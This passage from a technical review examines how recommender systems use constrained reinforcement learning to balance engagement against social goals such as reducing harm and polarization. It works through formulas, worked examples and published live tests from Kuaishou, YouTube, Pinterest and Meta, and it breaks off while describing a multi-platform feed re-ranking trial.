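A limit on the average score lets one very good session make up for several bad ones, but other kinds of limit allow less of this. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on an average from limits on a probability, such as a rule that at least 90% of sessions must reach the required score. Chow and colleagues also work with conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. The table gives the mixture with the highest engagement under each limit, with a required score of 35 in every case.

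| Limit | Best mixture | E | Sessions below 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all sessions | 79% A, 21% C | 91.4 | 79% |
| At least 90% of sessions | 10% A, 90% B | 86.5 | 10% |
| Average of the worst 10% of sessions | 2.5% A, 97.5% B | 85.4 | 2.5% |
| Every session | 100% B | 85.0 | 0% |

Moving from the first limit to the last lowers engagement by 6.4 points and removes every session below 35. In this example, most of that drop in engagement happens in the first step, from the average to the 90% rule.

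The right limit depends on the harm. If a feed slowly makes people more hostile, a limit on the average over several weeks may be adequate. It works badly for threats or posts that encourage self-harm, because a calm feed later in the week does not undo the harm of seeing them. The average also ignores who receives which feed. A platform could meet the limit by giving A to the same 79% of users every day, unless it set a separate limit for the worst-affected users.

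De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, argue for including fairness to users and creators in the objective as a soft constraint over a period of time, instead of enforcing it at every recommendation. Strict enforcement can greatly reduce engagement in the short run. They also warn that a one-time correction may not last, because users' reactions keep feeding back into the system. Their argument is strongest for goals such as showing users a balanced range of opinions, which no single feed has to achieve by itself.

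A discount factor can also weaken a limit on harm. If the system discounts future harm as it discounts future minutes of engagement, a policy can meet the limit by postponing the harm. Chow and colleagues leave out the discount when they limit the probability of a bad outcome, because in safety problems a later threat often matters as much as a present one.

### Staying close to the existing ranker

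Another way to balance the two goals does without an engagement score. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Consequential ranking algorithms and long-term welfare*, treat the platform's current ranking policy as the standard for what users want. Their method lowers a long-term social cost, such as the amount of misinformation near the top, and charges the new policy for moving away from the old one. It minimises the average of

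social cost + κ × log(π(feed) / π₀(feed))

where π₀(feed) is the probability that the old policy would show a given feed, π(feed) is the probability under the new policy, and κ sets the price of departing from the old policy. Averaged over the new policy's feeds, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

For a single decision, the best new policy multiplies each old probability by exp(−cost/κ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the old policy shows a hostile feed 90% of the time and a calm one 10%, with social costs of 2 and 0. The hostile feed's share falls to 55% if κ is 1 and to 14% if κ is 0.5.

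In tests on synthetic and Reddit data, the method could reduce misinformation and make discussions more civil without moving far from the original rankings. Distance from the old policy is only a proxy for lost engagement, though. Two equally large departures can have very different effects on how long people stay, but the formula penalizes them equally.

### The policy-gradient update

A real ranking policy is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time. In a policy-gradient method, the network gives every possible feed a probability and the system draws one to show. If the reward is good, the system adjusts the parameters to make that feed more likely in similar situations. The basic update, known as REINFORCE, is

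θ ← θ + η × r × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, s for the state and a for the feed shown. π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave that feed, and r is the reward. Moving θ in the direction ∇ log π(a|s) makes the feed more likely. The step size η can differ from the one used for λ.

Engineers usually subtract an average reward, called a baseline, from r, so that a feed becomes more likely only if it did better than usual. Suppose a simple policy has one adjustable score for each of two feeds and shows each feed half the time. The average reward is 2, and the first feed has just earned 3. With η at 0.1, one update raises that feed's probability from 50% to about 52.5%. A reward of 1 would have lowered it to about 47.5%.

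The method needs no changes to train on two goals because the reward, r = E + wS, combines them. Each update is the engagement update plus w times the social score update. When the two would move the parameters in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Constrained training replaces w with λ, which changes during training. Designers normally make λ change more slowly than the policy so that the policy can respond to each value.

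The reward r can cover a single visit or the discounted total of all later visits. Yang and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so their system at Pinterest is a one-step learner. They averaged over a whole batch of requests for each update because the reward from one request is very noisy.

Even so, training often failed. Only one of the six reported configurations passed both offline checks. It used REINFORCE with about 1,000 possible settings of the ranking weights. The other five used actor-critic methods, which train a second network to estimate the expected reward. This comparison doesn't settle whether REINFORCE works better, because four of those five also had a larger set of possible actions, and the table includes no test of REINFORCE on the larger sets.

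### Learning from logged data

A platform would rather not try out half-trained policies on live users, and it already has logged data from the policy it runs now. The old policy chose what to show, however, so the log contains many examples of the feeds it favoured and few of the others. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each recorded reward by

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where β(a|s) is the probability that the old policy would choose action a in state s, and π(a|s) is the same probability under the new policy. The average of these weighted rewards estimates what the new policy would have earned.

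Suppose the old policy showed a post with probability 0.02 and the new one would show it with probability 0.20. Each showing in the old policy's log then counts ten times. In 10,000 logged decisions, the old policy showed the post about 200 times, and if 5% of viewers liked it, the log contains about 10 likes. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 100 likes under the new policy, which is right on average. But the log could easily contain 7 or 13 likes by chance, which would change the estimate to 70 or 130. The estimate from the log would typically be off by about 32 likes, compared with about 10 for a live trial of the new policy with 10,000 decisions.

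Jeunen and colleagues measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of fresh observations from the new policy that would be equally informative. If the new policy splits the remaining 80% among the other posts in the old proportions, the common formula gives an effective sample size of about 3,800 for the 10,000 records in this example.

Engineers can reduce the noise by clipping the weights at a maximum, but a maximum of 5 would cut the estimate in the example from 100 likes to 50. They can also divide the total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. Jeunen and colleagues also train on a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of the range that the data support, because otherwise the learner tends to choose policies that look good in the log only by chance.

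No correction helps when β is 0. A system that always sorts posts by score, as X's does, gives every order but one a probability of zero, so the platform cannot learn from its log how users would have reacted to the other orders. It has to add some randomness first. Yang and colleagues added randomness to no more than 0.5% of ad requests.

### Ranking a whole list

A feed multiplies these difficulties. The Plackett–Luce model, which Tabibian and colleagues use, gives an ordered list a probability by filling one place at a time:

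P(list) = Π v(post in place k) / Σ v(posts not yet placed)

where v is a positive value that the policy gives each post. If three posts have values of 3, 2 and 1, the policy ranks them in that order with probability 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1, or 1/3. The reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5 × 3/3... = 1/15.

Even a short recorded list can therefore have a large weight. If a new policy gives the three posts values of 1, 2 and 3 instead, the probability of the reversed list rises from 1/15 to 1/3, so the list counts five times as much.

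Reweighting is much less reliable for longer lists, because the ratios for each position are multiplied together. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten choices, the whole list has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A few records can then dominate the estimate. For this reason, Tabibian and colleagues found reweighting impractical when the old ranker seldom produces the lists that the new one prefers. They instead train on fresh lists from the new policy. This requires a model of how users would respond, so the quality of the result depends on the accuracy of that model.

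Another problem is assigning credit to individual posts when the reward is a return visit, since that reward applies to the whole feed. If a user sees 35 posts and comes back the next day, the update makes all 35 more likely to be shown, including any that nearly drove the user away. The policy can only learn which posts helped from a very large number of visits.

### Learning the weights

De Pasquale and colleagues describe policy-gradient recommenders as largely experimental and not yet widely used in production. Several companies do use reinforcement learning in live ranking systems, but for a smaller task than ordering a whole feed. The existing ranker still predicts clicks, likes and other actions, and the learned policy sets only the handful of weights that combine those predictions.

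Jeunen and colleagues did this for two short-video platforms, each with more than 160 million monthly users. The ranker predicted nine kinds of behaviour. The learner searched for the weights that would most advance the company's overall goal, such as long-term growth, which the company calls its "North Star". To collect data, the platform randomised the weights for 4.5 million users over three weeks.

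Retention was still too noisy to learn from. The range of plausible effects for the new weights included a 300% rise in retained users, which no change to a ranking could achieve. The researchers replaced retention with the combination of faster measures that had most reliably detected the effects of past experiments.

They then tested the learned weights on live users for two weeks. On the first platform, with 6.4 million users in the test, the combined measure rose by between 0.04% and 0.27% (95% confidence interval), but there was no clear effect on retention itself (−0.05% to +0.07%). Training can therefore increase the reward without a detectable change in the goal behind it. On the second platform, with 10 million users, retention rose by between 0.01% and 0.25%.

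Researchers disagree about how to randomise the weights. Jeunen and colleagues advise against drawing each weight evenly from a fixed range, because when there are many weights, nearly every draw includes at least one extreme value. With eight weights, only about one draw in six keeps all of them within the middle 80% of their ranges. They prefer a bell-shaped distribution around the current weights. Yang and colleagues at Pinterest tried a bell-shaped distribution but found that it produced too few examples far from the current settings, so they drew evenly. The number of weights probably explains much of the difference, since the Pinterest team had tied its weights into three groups.

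A newer Pinterest system chooses weights separately for each visit. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe how it works on the site's home feed. It controls two weights, one for saving a post and one for viewing posts related to another post. Each has seven possible values, which makes 49 pairs. The system tried pairs at random on 1.25% of requests and learned to predict both outcomes for each pair and each user. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

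α × (predicted related views) + (1 − α) × (predicted saves)

The system predicts the two outcomes separately, so staff can change α without retraining it. They compared 25 values of α on logged data and tested three on live users for two weeks. With α at 0.17, saves rose by 2.26% and related views fell by 0.21%. With α at 0.24, saves rose by 0.66% and related views rose by 0.30%.

The gain came from personalizing the weights. Saves rose by 0.12% when the system chose weights for each user, but fell by 0.24% when the team gave every user the average of those weights. A social score could replace either outcome, but Pinterest's system did not include one.

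The paper reports correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between the predicted and actual changes. Each rests on only three points, and a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted changes are the right size. For the middle value of α, the prediction from logged data was a 0.41% rise in related views, but they fell by 0.04% in the live test. For less active users, one setting was predicted to raise saves by 3.12% but lowered them by 1.42%. Errors like these matter more for keeping a limit than for ranking the options. If a platform required S to stay above c, a policy could meet that limit on logged data and break it as soon as it went live.

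### What counts as success

All these systems need a measure of success before they can learn any weights. Yang and colleagues trained their ad system with different rewards and tested each version on live users, which showed how much the results depend on this measure. The table shows the changes within the traffic the system controlled.

| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Rate of clicks over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
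|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus user value, adjusted to the type of campaign | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks, with the same weights for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. The revenue change in the first row was not statistically significant. Leaving user value out of the reward raised revenue slightly but reduced conversions by much more. User value was measured as a weighted sum of predicted clicks and conversions. People had chosen those weights, so the learner replaced one set of hand-picked weights but still depended on another.

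*GRADE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for shopping search on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The system draws 20 sets of weights for each search and shifts towards those that score above the group's average. It also limits the size of each update and penalises distance from an earlier policy. With a reward based only on users' recorded actions, clicks rose by 1.04% but sales value per thousand views fell by 0.46%. The team then added to the reward the ranker's own predictions and a hand-written rule that kept the weights in proportions reflecting its commercial priorities, with orders as the leading goal. With this reward, clicks rose by 0.60% and sales value per thousand views rose by 0.52%.

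Work published since then has used only commercial measures. *UniRec* (2026) reports a live test of learned score combinations at Kuaishou, in which watch time rose by 0.675% and active users by 0.189%. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on shopping search, criticizes earlier systems, including GRADE, for learning from purchases or hand-built measures of satisfaction and retention instead of the final goal for each user. Its method learns a score for each item from that final goal, which people must still choose.

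For a social objective, this makes the argument circular. In the three-policy example, a learner that chose w by its effect on engagement would keep w low and select A, while one that chose w by its effect on the social score would raise w and select C. To reach any other result, the learner would need a measure of success that already contains the trade-off between E and S, which w was supposed to express.

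A platform could avoid this circularity by measuring retention and giving the social score whatever weight helps keep users. That weight would depend on how long the platform waits to measure retention. In Facebook's experiment, removing quality scores produced an early gain that later turned into a loss. A learner with three weeks of data, as in the study by Jeunen and colleagues, would probably have given quality less weight.

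## What happened when rankers were trained this way?

Kuaishou and YouTube have each published live tests in which reinforcement learning trained a single ranking policy for several goals, but neither reported a social goal. Kuaishou's secondary goals were other engagement signals, and YouTube did not name its secondary goals. Researchers who tried to limit harm through ranking worked with simulated users. Meta has used reinforcement learning against abuse in a live system, but that system does not rank posts.

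### Watch time and shares at Kuaishou

Kuaishou shows one short video at a time, so each video is a step in the Markov decision process. A session ends when the user leaves the app. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) and *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describe the method Kuaishou's researchers used. The main reward was watch time, and the secondary reward was based on whether the user shared, downloaded or commented on the video.

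The policy produces a list of numbers describing the user's current tastes. The system compares this list with a similar one for each candidate video and plays the best match next.

Every video produces some watch time, but most produce no other response. In KuaiRand, a public dataset of 68 million video views that the researchers used for offline tests, users liked 1.61% of videos, commented on 0.24%, and pressed "hate" on 0.048%. If one network estimates the sum of these rewards, watch time dominates its estimate, so the Kuaishou team trained a separate critic network for each reward.

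They also trained in two stages. In the first, a policy learned only to earn interactions. In the second, a new policy learned to increase watch time but paid a penalty for moving away from the first. With one secondary goal, the best new policy for a given state is

π(a) ∝ π₂(a) × exp(A(a) / λ)

where π₂(a) is the probability that the interaction policy would choose action a, A(a) is the extra watch time the action brings compared with what the critic expected, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the interaction policy picks video X 60% of the time and video Y 40%, and Y brings one more unit of watch time. With λ at 1, the new policy picks Y about 64% of the time. With λ at 4, it picks Y only 46% of the time. The formula resembles the one that Tabibian and colleagues used to stay near a platform's existing ranker, except that here the reference is a policy trained for the secondary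 goal. A platform could train that first policy on a social score instead.

For the live test, the researchers trained each policy for a couple of days, froze it, and compared it with the platform's usual supervised ranker for one day. In the 2022 account, 80% of users kept the usual ranker and each of the four learned policies served 5%. The table gives the 2023 results.

| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
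|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, a weighted sum | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues say that a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions is statistically significant on the platform. By that standard, the two-stage policy clearly raised watch time, shares and downloads, while the drop in comments could be due to chance. The 2022 figures are almost the same, and two rows match exactly, so the two papers probably report the same experiment rather than a replication.

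The researchers attributed the fall in comments to a natural trade-off with watch time, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy with no reward for watch time also failed to raise comments. A more likely cause is that the secondary reward treated shares, downloads and comments as the same event, so the policy could earn it from shares and downloads alone. A social score that added up insults and false news could fail in the same way, because a fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

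The word "constrained" also overstates what the live test involved. Cai and colleagues label the weighted-sum policy RCPO, after a published method that adjusts the penalty multiplier during training. But in 2022 they gave the same four figures for an ordinary actor-critic policy with a fixed weight, and explained that they kept multipliers fixed because they found it hard to say what level of interactions to require. The live test therefore seems to compare the two-stage method with a weighted sum at a single setting, and a different weight might have done better. The two-stage policy also had no minimum level of interactions to meet. Its penalty kept it near a policy that earned many interactions, but comments could still fall without violating a constraint. The team described watch time as the scarce resource that companies compete for, and wrote that the other responses "could be sacrificed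 mildly".

The offline results were more favorable. On KuaiRand, the two-stage policy raised comments by 15.6% compared with a policy that imitated the logged one. The live test used a different baseline and different data, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but no one could have predicted the live fall in comments from the offline figure.

The offline results, unlike the live ones, also covered the "hate" button, the response closest to a measure of harm. The two-stage policy cut its use by 18.8%, whereas the weighted sum raised it by 28.1%, because watch time outweighed such a rare signal. A method that searched for a Pareto optimal policy cut it by 57% but lost 7.4% of watch time.

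### Whole lists at YouTube

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that replaced YouTube's hand-built ranking formula. YouTube launched it first on the page where people watch a video, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. The main reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch, using a metric the company had developed earlier.

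The system assumes that a user reads a list from the top. At each video the user clicks with probability p, leaves the page with probability q, or moves on to the next video. Leaving has a value too, because the user may return through another page. The system therefore credits each video with its lift, L, the future satisfaction expected after a click minus the future satisfaction expected after leaving. The researchers proved that, under these assumptions, the best list sorts videos by

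p / (p + q) × L

Suppose video A has a click probability of 0.10, a leaving probability of 0.10 and a lift of 4. For video B, these values are 0.06, 0.02 and 3. The formula gives A a score of 2.00 and B 2.25, so B goes first. Sorting by p × L alone would put A first, at 0.40 against 0.18. The expected lift of the list is 0.10 × 4 + 0.80 × 0.06 × 3 = 0.544 with A on top, and 0.06 × 3 + 0.92 × 0.10 × 4 = 0.548 with B on top. A gets more clicks, but it also makes more people leave, including some who would have clicked on B.

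YouTube began with the simpler version, p × L. In live experiments lasting weeks, this version raised the satisfaction measure by 0.21% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%) over the old formula. Adding the leaving probability raised it by a further 0.66% (0.60% to 0.72%).

Another experiment set the value of leaving to zero, as if a user who left the page were gone for good. Satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team that measured only its own page would have launched the worse policy. A platform could make the same mistake with a social score if it measured hostility in one feed while its ranking pushed users towards hostility elsewhere on the service.

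YouTube avoids much of the trouble with logged data by continually collecting fresh data. The policy trains on what users did over the past few days under the current ranking, and occasionally moves a random video to the top to learn how people respond. The policy has only about 10,000 parameters, and each version can train on a small share of traffic, such as 1%, so engineers can run the live policy and many experimental ones at the same time, each learning from its own users.

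The team had been combining the main reward with secondary ones at fixed weights, and any change to the model, even an unrelated one, could shift the balance between them. With the constraint algorithm, the system now estimates the lift for each reward separately and recalculates the weights during training. It uses the randomly promoted videos to measure how strongly the combined score correlates with each secondary reward. It then chooses the weights that disturb the main goal least while keeping every correlation above a set minimum.

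As an example of the benefit, the paper reports that a change to the model's architecture moved a secondary measure by 13.15% under the old weights but only 1.46% under the new algorithm. If that measure had been a social score, a routine upgrade could have accidentally undone months of work on it.

A minimum correlation with a safety score is still weaker than a limit on harm. If the supply of harmful videos doubled, the ranking policy could keep the same correlation, and so meet the constraint, while showing users many more harmful videos. The algorithm also records a reward of zero for any video the user does not click, and the model is based on the assumption that only clicked videos affect the future. This is reasonable for long videos, since a thumbnail seen in passing probably matters little. But on a text feed, a user can read an entire insult without clicking on it, so a platform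 that used YouTube's method there would have to count what people saw as well as what they clicked.

### Second goals in live systems

Live rankers trained on several goals nearly always combine one engagement measure with another, or with satisfaction or sales. The table covers the two systems above and the earlier examples from Pinterest and Kuaishou's shopping search.

| Live system | Main goal | Other goals |
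|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, short videos | Watch time | Shares, downloads and comments |
| YouTube | Satisfaction with watches | Not named |
| Kuaishou, shopping search | Orders | Clicks and other recorded actions |
| Pinterest, home feed | Saves | Views of related posts |
| Pinterest, advertisements | Revenue | Predicted clicks and conversions |

None of the five systems' named goals is a social objective. But five systems are a small sample, companies choose what to publish, and YouTube's unnamed goals could include one. Platforms do put social measures into live ranking, as Facebook did in its experiments with quality scores and "worth your time" surveys, but those experiments used supervised predictions and weights that people chose. The evidence lacks a published result from a live ranking policy that learned from a social reward by reinforcement learning.

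Work since YouTube's paper has mostly tried to define satisfaction better. *SaFRO* (2026), a system for short-video search, uses what the user does next to estimate one satisfaction score for the whole list of results. If the user rewrites the query, the reward is zero, because the first results apparently failed.

Such a reward comes closer to what the user wanted than a count of clicks, but it still depends on engagement. During training, *SaFRO* gives more weight to examples followed by further clicks and long plays, treating these as stronger evidence of satisfaction. An example from a user who found the answer at once and put the phone away would therefore get less weight than one from a user who stayed for an hour.

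### Acting on abuse at Meta

Meta's system comes closer to a public-interest goal. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide how Instagram and Facebook should respond to accounts that appeared to be scraping (using software to copy other people's data). On Instagram, the options included a warning, a test to tell people from programs, a code sent by text message, a forced logout, a temporary ban, and doing nothing. The researchers mention lowering the visibility of posts as a possible response to abuse, but did not test it.

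The system is a contextual bandit. For each suspicious account and each possible action, it predicts how much scraping will follow, how many days the account will be active, and on how many days its owner will report a bug. The last two are proxies for harm to genuine users. The system then picks the action with the best weighted sum of these predictions, with some randomness so that it keeps learning. A separate process tries different weights on a sample of the previous day's accounts and keeps the weights that reduce abuse most without exceeding the limit people have set for each kind of harm.

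The live tests ran in 2023, with roughly half a million accounts in each group on each platform. Compared with the old rules, scraping fell by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with each request weighted by how much personal information it returned. Much of the difference came from the rules that the system replaced. Instagram's old rule simply disabled an account when a detection score was high enough, while Facebook's rules also considered the account's age and history. The team had also spent less time tuning the new system for Facebook. The 59% drop therefore reflects the simplicity of Instagram's old rule as much as the effect of reinforcement learning.

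Wilson and colleagues report no negative impact on users, but they measured active days mostly on automated accounts. The test included only accounts that at least one classifier had flagged, at a threshold where about nine in ten flags were correct. If genuine users made up a tenth of this group and were as active as the rest, a 10% loss of their active days would lower the average by only 1%. Average active days rose by 1.4% on Instagram and fell by 0.43% on Facebook. The Facebook drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), but under the same assumptions it would mean a loss of about 4% for genuine users if they accounted for all of it.

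Bug reports offered little extra protection. The Instagram model predicted them badly, with an error of 1.13 on a scale where always predicting zero would score 1. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the reports, which fewer than three accounts in a thousand filed. A ranker rewarded for avoiding rare, serious harm would have the same problem, since its model might see very few examples.

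The system was also too harsh on people who used Instagram's mobile website. Nobody had thought to measure these users separately, so the reward did little to discourage harming them. When the team noticed, it added a penalty for their lost active days. In the following week, active days on the mobile site were 68% higher than in the week before the change, and scraping was 12% lower. There was no control group, so other events may account for part of the difference.

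Scrapers adapted too. When Instagram added a warning that users had to acknowledge, the system chose it in 13% of cases. A month later it chose the warning in 4% of cases, because some scrapers had learned to get past it and the system had switched to other actions. The system could adjust because it retrained every day on the results of its own choices.

Scraping suits this approach because each request belongs to an account, the platform can count requests within days, and the action falls on the account that made them. The model even leaves out any effect that acting on one account has on others. Ranking for a social objective is harder, because the harm from one post is spread over many readers and may show only in how they later treat other people.

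### The worst-affected users

In *Building healthy recommendation sequences for everyone* (2020), Singh, Halpern and colleagues addressed harm in the ranking itself. Their policy balanced an engagement reward against "health risk", a score for harm that accumulates over a user's whole sequence of recommendations, and limited that risk for the worst-affected users. They tested the policy in simulation.

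Averages can hide such users. Suppose that over a month, nine out of ten users have a harm score of 1 and the tenth has a score of 21. The mean is 3, the same as if all ten had scored 3. But the average for the worst tenth is 21 in the first case and 3 in the second. This tail average is called conditional value-at-risk, and Chow and colleagues used it to limit bad outcomes.

The two measures reward different improvements. A platform could remove the last point of harm from each of the nine users, or remove nine points from the tenth. Both changes lower the mean to 2.1, but only the second lowers the worst tenth's harm, from 21 to 12.

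| Ten users' harm scores | Mean | Worst tenth | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at 21 | 3.0 | 21 | 11 |
| Nine at 0, one at 21 | 2.1 | 21 | 10.5 |
| Nine at 1, one at 12 | 2.1 | 12 | 6.5 |
| Ten at 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |

To train a policy on the tail, a learner needs a formula that does not require sorting all users after every update. The standard one is

tail average = minimum over t of [ t + (1/α) × mean of max(0, H − t) ]

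where H is a user's total harm, α is the share of users in the tail, and t is a threshold that the learner adjusts along with the policy. In the first row of the table, α is 0.1. If t is 11, only one user lies above it, by 10 points, so the mean excess is 1 and the formula gives 11 + 1/0.1 = 21. A threshold of 0 would give 0 + 3/0.1 = 30, which is larger, so the learner would raise t. Users below the threshold add nothing to the penalty, and training concentrates on the others.

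It also matters whether the platform limits harm in the worst tenth of sessions or among the worst-affected tenth of users. A user exposed to 3 points of harm every day for a week accumulates 21 points, while a user with a single bad session might accumulate 9. A limit on the worst sessions would focus on the second user. To protect the first, the platform has to keep a running total for each user and include it in the state, so that the policy can respond as the total grows.

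The tail is harder to measure than the mean. With 10,000 users, the worst tenth contains only 1,000, and its members change whenever the policy does. Errors in the harm score also make the tail look worse than it is. If every user's true score were 3 and the classifier added normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the apparent worst tenth would average about 4.8, even though no user was worse off than another. A learner might then focus much of its effort on users whose harm was overestimated.

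Computing time seems to be less of an obstacle. *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, published in 2024, applied the same tail measure to an ordinary recommender, which learned to reduce error for the users it served worst instead of average error. Training took about as long as with the fastest standard method. The work addressed recommendation accuracy and did not use reinforcement learning or a harm score.

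### When recommendations change what users want

A harm penalty can fail even when the harm score is accurate, if the designers assume that users' tastes stay the same. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues showed this in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), using a mathematical model and a test on simulated film viewers. Their method improves the policy directly with gradients, without reinforcement learning, but the same problem could affect a reinforcement learner with the wrong model of its users.

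In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items. A user who finds nothing appealing in the recommendations chooses something else from the whole internet, where harmful items exist. If C is the probability that the user accepts a recommendation and h is the share of harmful items among the user's other choices, then the probability of harm is (1 − C) × h. With a penalty λ on harm, the objective becomes

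C − λ(1 − C)h = C(1 + λh) − λh

If the user's tastes are fixed, h is also fixed, and the objective always rises with C. The best policy is therefore to show whatever the user is most likely to click, whether λ is 0, 1 or 100, so even a heavy penalty on harm in the reward would not change the feed.

This result depends on harmful material being found only outside the platform. But social media feeds host some of it, and harmful posts can attract clicks. A penalty could therefore change a feed's ranking even if users' tastes stayed fixed, because the policy could lower C slightly by leaving out a popular harmful post.

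Chee and colleagues then let tastes change. They describe a user by a list of numbers, u, and each item by another, v. After the user chooses an item, the profile becomes

new u = βu₀ + αv + (1 − α − β)u

where u₀ is the user's inherent taste and α is the pull of the chosen item. In the main experiment, β was 0.15 and α was 0.5 for a harmless film, so half of the new profile came from the last film, 15% from inherent taste and 35% from the previous profile. Now h depends on past recommendations. A harmless film that resembles harmful ones can win a click today and make the user more likely to choose a harmful film later.

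To handle this, the researchers' method calculates at every step how a change in the policy would change where the user's profile settles, and takes that into account. They proved that a more obvious method, which alternates between finding the best policy for the user's present profile and calculating where the profile will settle, can end up arbitrarily far from the best result. Each policy step in that method treats the profile as fixed, so the penalty again has no effect.

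The test used 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, and users' starting tastes were estimated from real film ratings. A film counted as harmful if the film database IMDb rated it "severe" in any of five categories, including violence and profanity. The penalty λ was 100. The table shows results after tastes had settled, both for a policy that assumed fixed tastes and for the one that accounted for change.

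| Genre | Clicks, fixed tastes assumed | Clicks, change included | Harm, fixed tastes assumed | Harm, change included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 77.8% | 81.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Adventure | 64.5% | 67.6% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Comedy | 64.5% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Fantasy | 60.3% | 64.9% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Science fiction | 74.9% | 81.2% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

Accounting for changing tastes raised clicks and reduced harm in every genre. This is partly because users in the model can encounter harm only after rejecting the recommendations, so more clicks tend to mean less harm. The headline improvement of up to 77% is for science fiction, relative to random recommendations. Relative to the policy that assumed fixed tastes, the improvement in the objective for that genre was about 37%. For fantasy films, the turn-taking method did as well on harm and slightly better on clicks, which shows that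 its theoretical failure does not always occur.

### What simulated users can show

The finding about the useless penalty follows from a few stated assumptions, so it does not need real users. A designer can check whether a planned system shares those assumptions. Simulations can show that an algorithm does not do what its designers intended, and they let researchers try policies that would be unethical to test on people. Researchers have also used simulations to study user tampering, as in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021).

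The size of the simulated gains depends on assumptions about users. In the film experiment, the same equations guided the policy and produced the users' choices. If real viewers tire of similar films instead of growing fonder of them, the calculated gains could shrink or disappear. Researchers can vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. When Chee and colleagues gave inherent taste more weight, for example, their method's advantage narrowed because no policy could move the users far. But simulated results can't show which assumptions are right for real people.

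Starting from real data helps only to a limited extent, because the ratings record which films people liked and the model has to supply how those people would have reacted to films they never saw. Chee and colleagues acknowledge this and note that offline datasets cannot provide the missing reactions. Their simulated viewers also react alone to a fixed set of films, so the model leaves out how other users and people who post would respond.

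Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more serious because training tends to favour policies whose results the simulator overestimates, as can also happen with logged data. Kuaishou saw comments fall in live use, and Pinterest's forecasts were wrong for less active users, even though both teams were predicting ordinary clicks and interactions from records of real behaviour. These results are a warning for simulating hostility between political groups, which would have to rely on much sparser data.

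One way to test such a simulator is to run it on an experiment that a platform has already done, without giving it the result, and check whether it predicts the direction and rough size of the change. Success on several different experiments would justify using it to choose policies for a small live trial. Reproducing only the data used to build it would be much weaker evidence, however realistic its simulated users looked.

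## What happens to people and to engagement when a feed is re-ranked for a social goal?

Several research teams have re-ranked real people's feeds to serve a social goal, but none of the experiments below used reinforcement learning. They used fixed rules, such as moving hostile posts down, that did not adapt to how users responded. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a ranking policy would learn to serve a social goal, but they do measure how much people change when a feed serves one, which gives an idea of what a social reward could achieve.

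Most of these trials measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The usual tool is a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 40 has a gap of 40, about the average in the broadest trial.

### Five rankers on three platforms

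That trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five rankers on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit. It ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Three rankers came from a competition among researchers. The organisers added the other two, which were built on scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API, and Jigsaw paid for part of that work.

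Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent up to 50 posts to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts and returned the result after half a second. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so both groups had the same delay. Everyone kept their normal feed for at least the first two weeks, which gave the researchers a baseline.

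Two of the rankers only reordered posts and comments. The first, "Uprank Bridging", favoured those that scored highly for traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", also subtracted points for insults, threats, moral outrage and similar traits. Each ranker moved a typical post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The other three brought in new posts. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as one in which a prominent conservative supports a Democratic politician. Add News filled up to 15% of the feed with stories from 95 outlets with high reliability ratings,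 matched to topics the user already saw.

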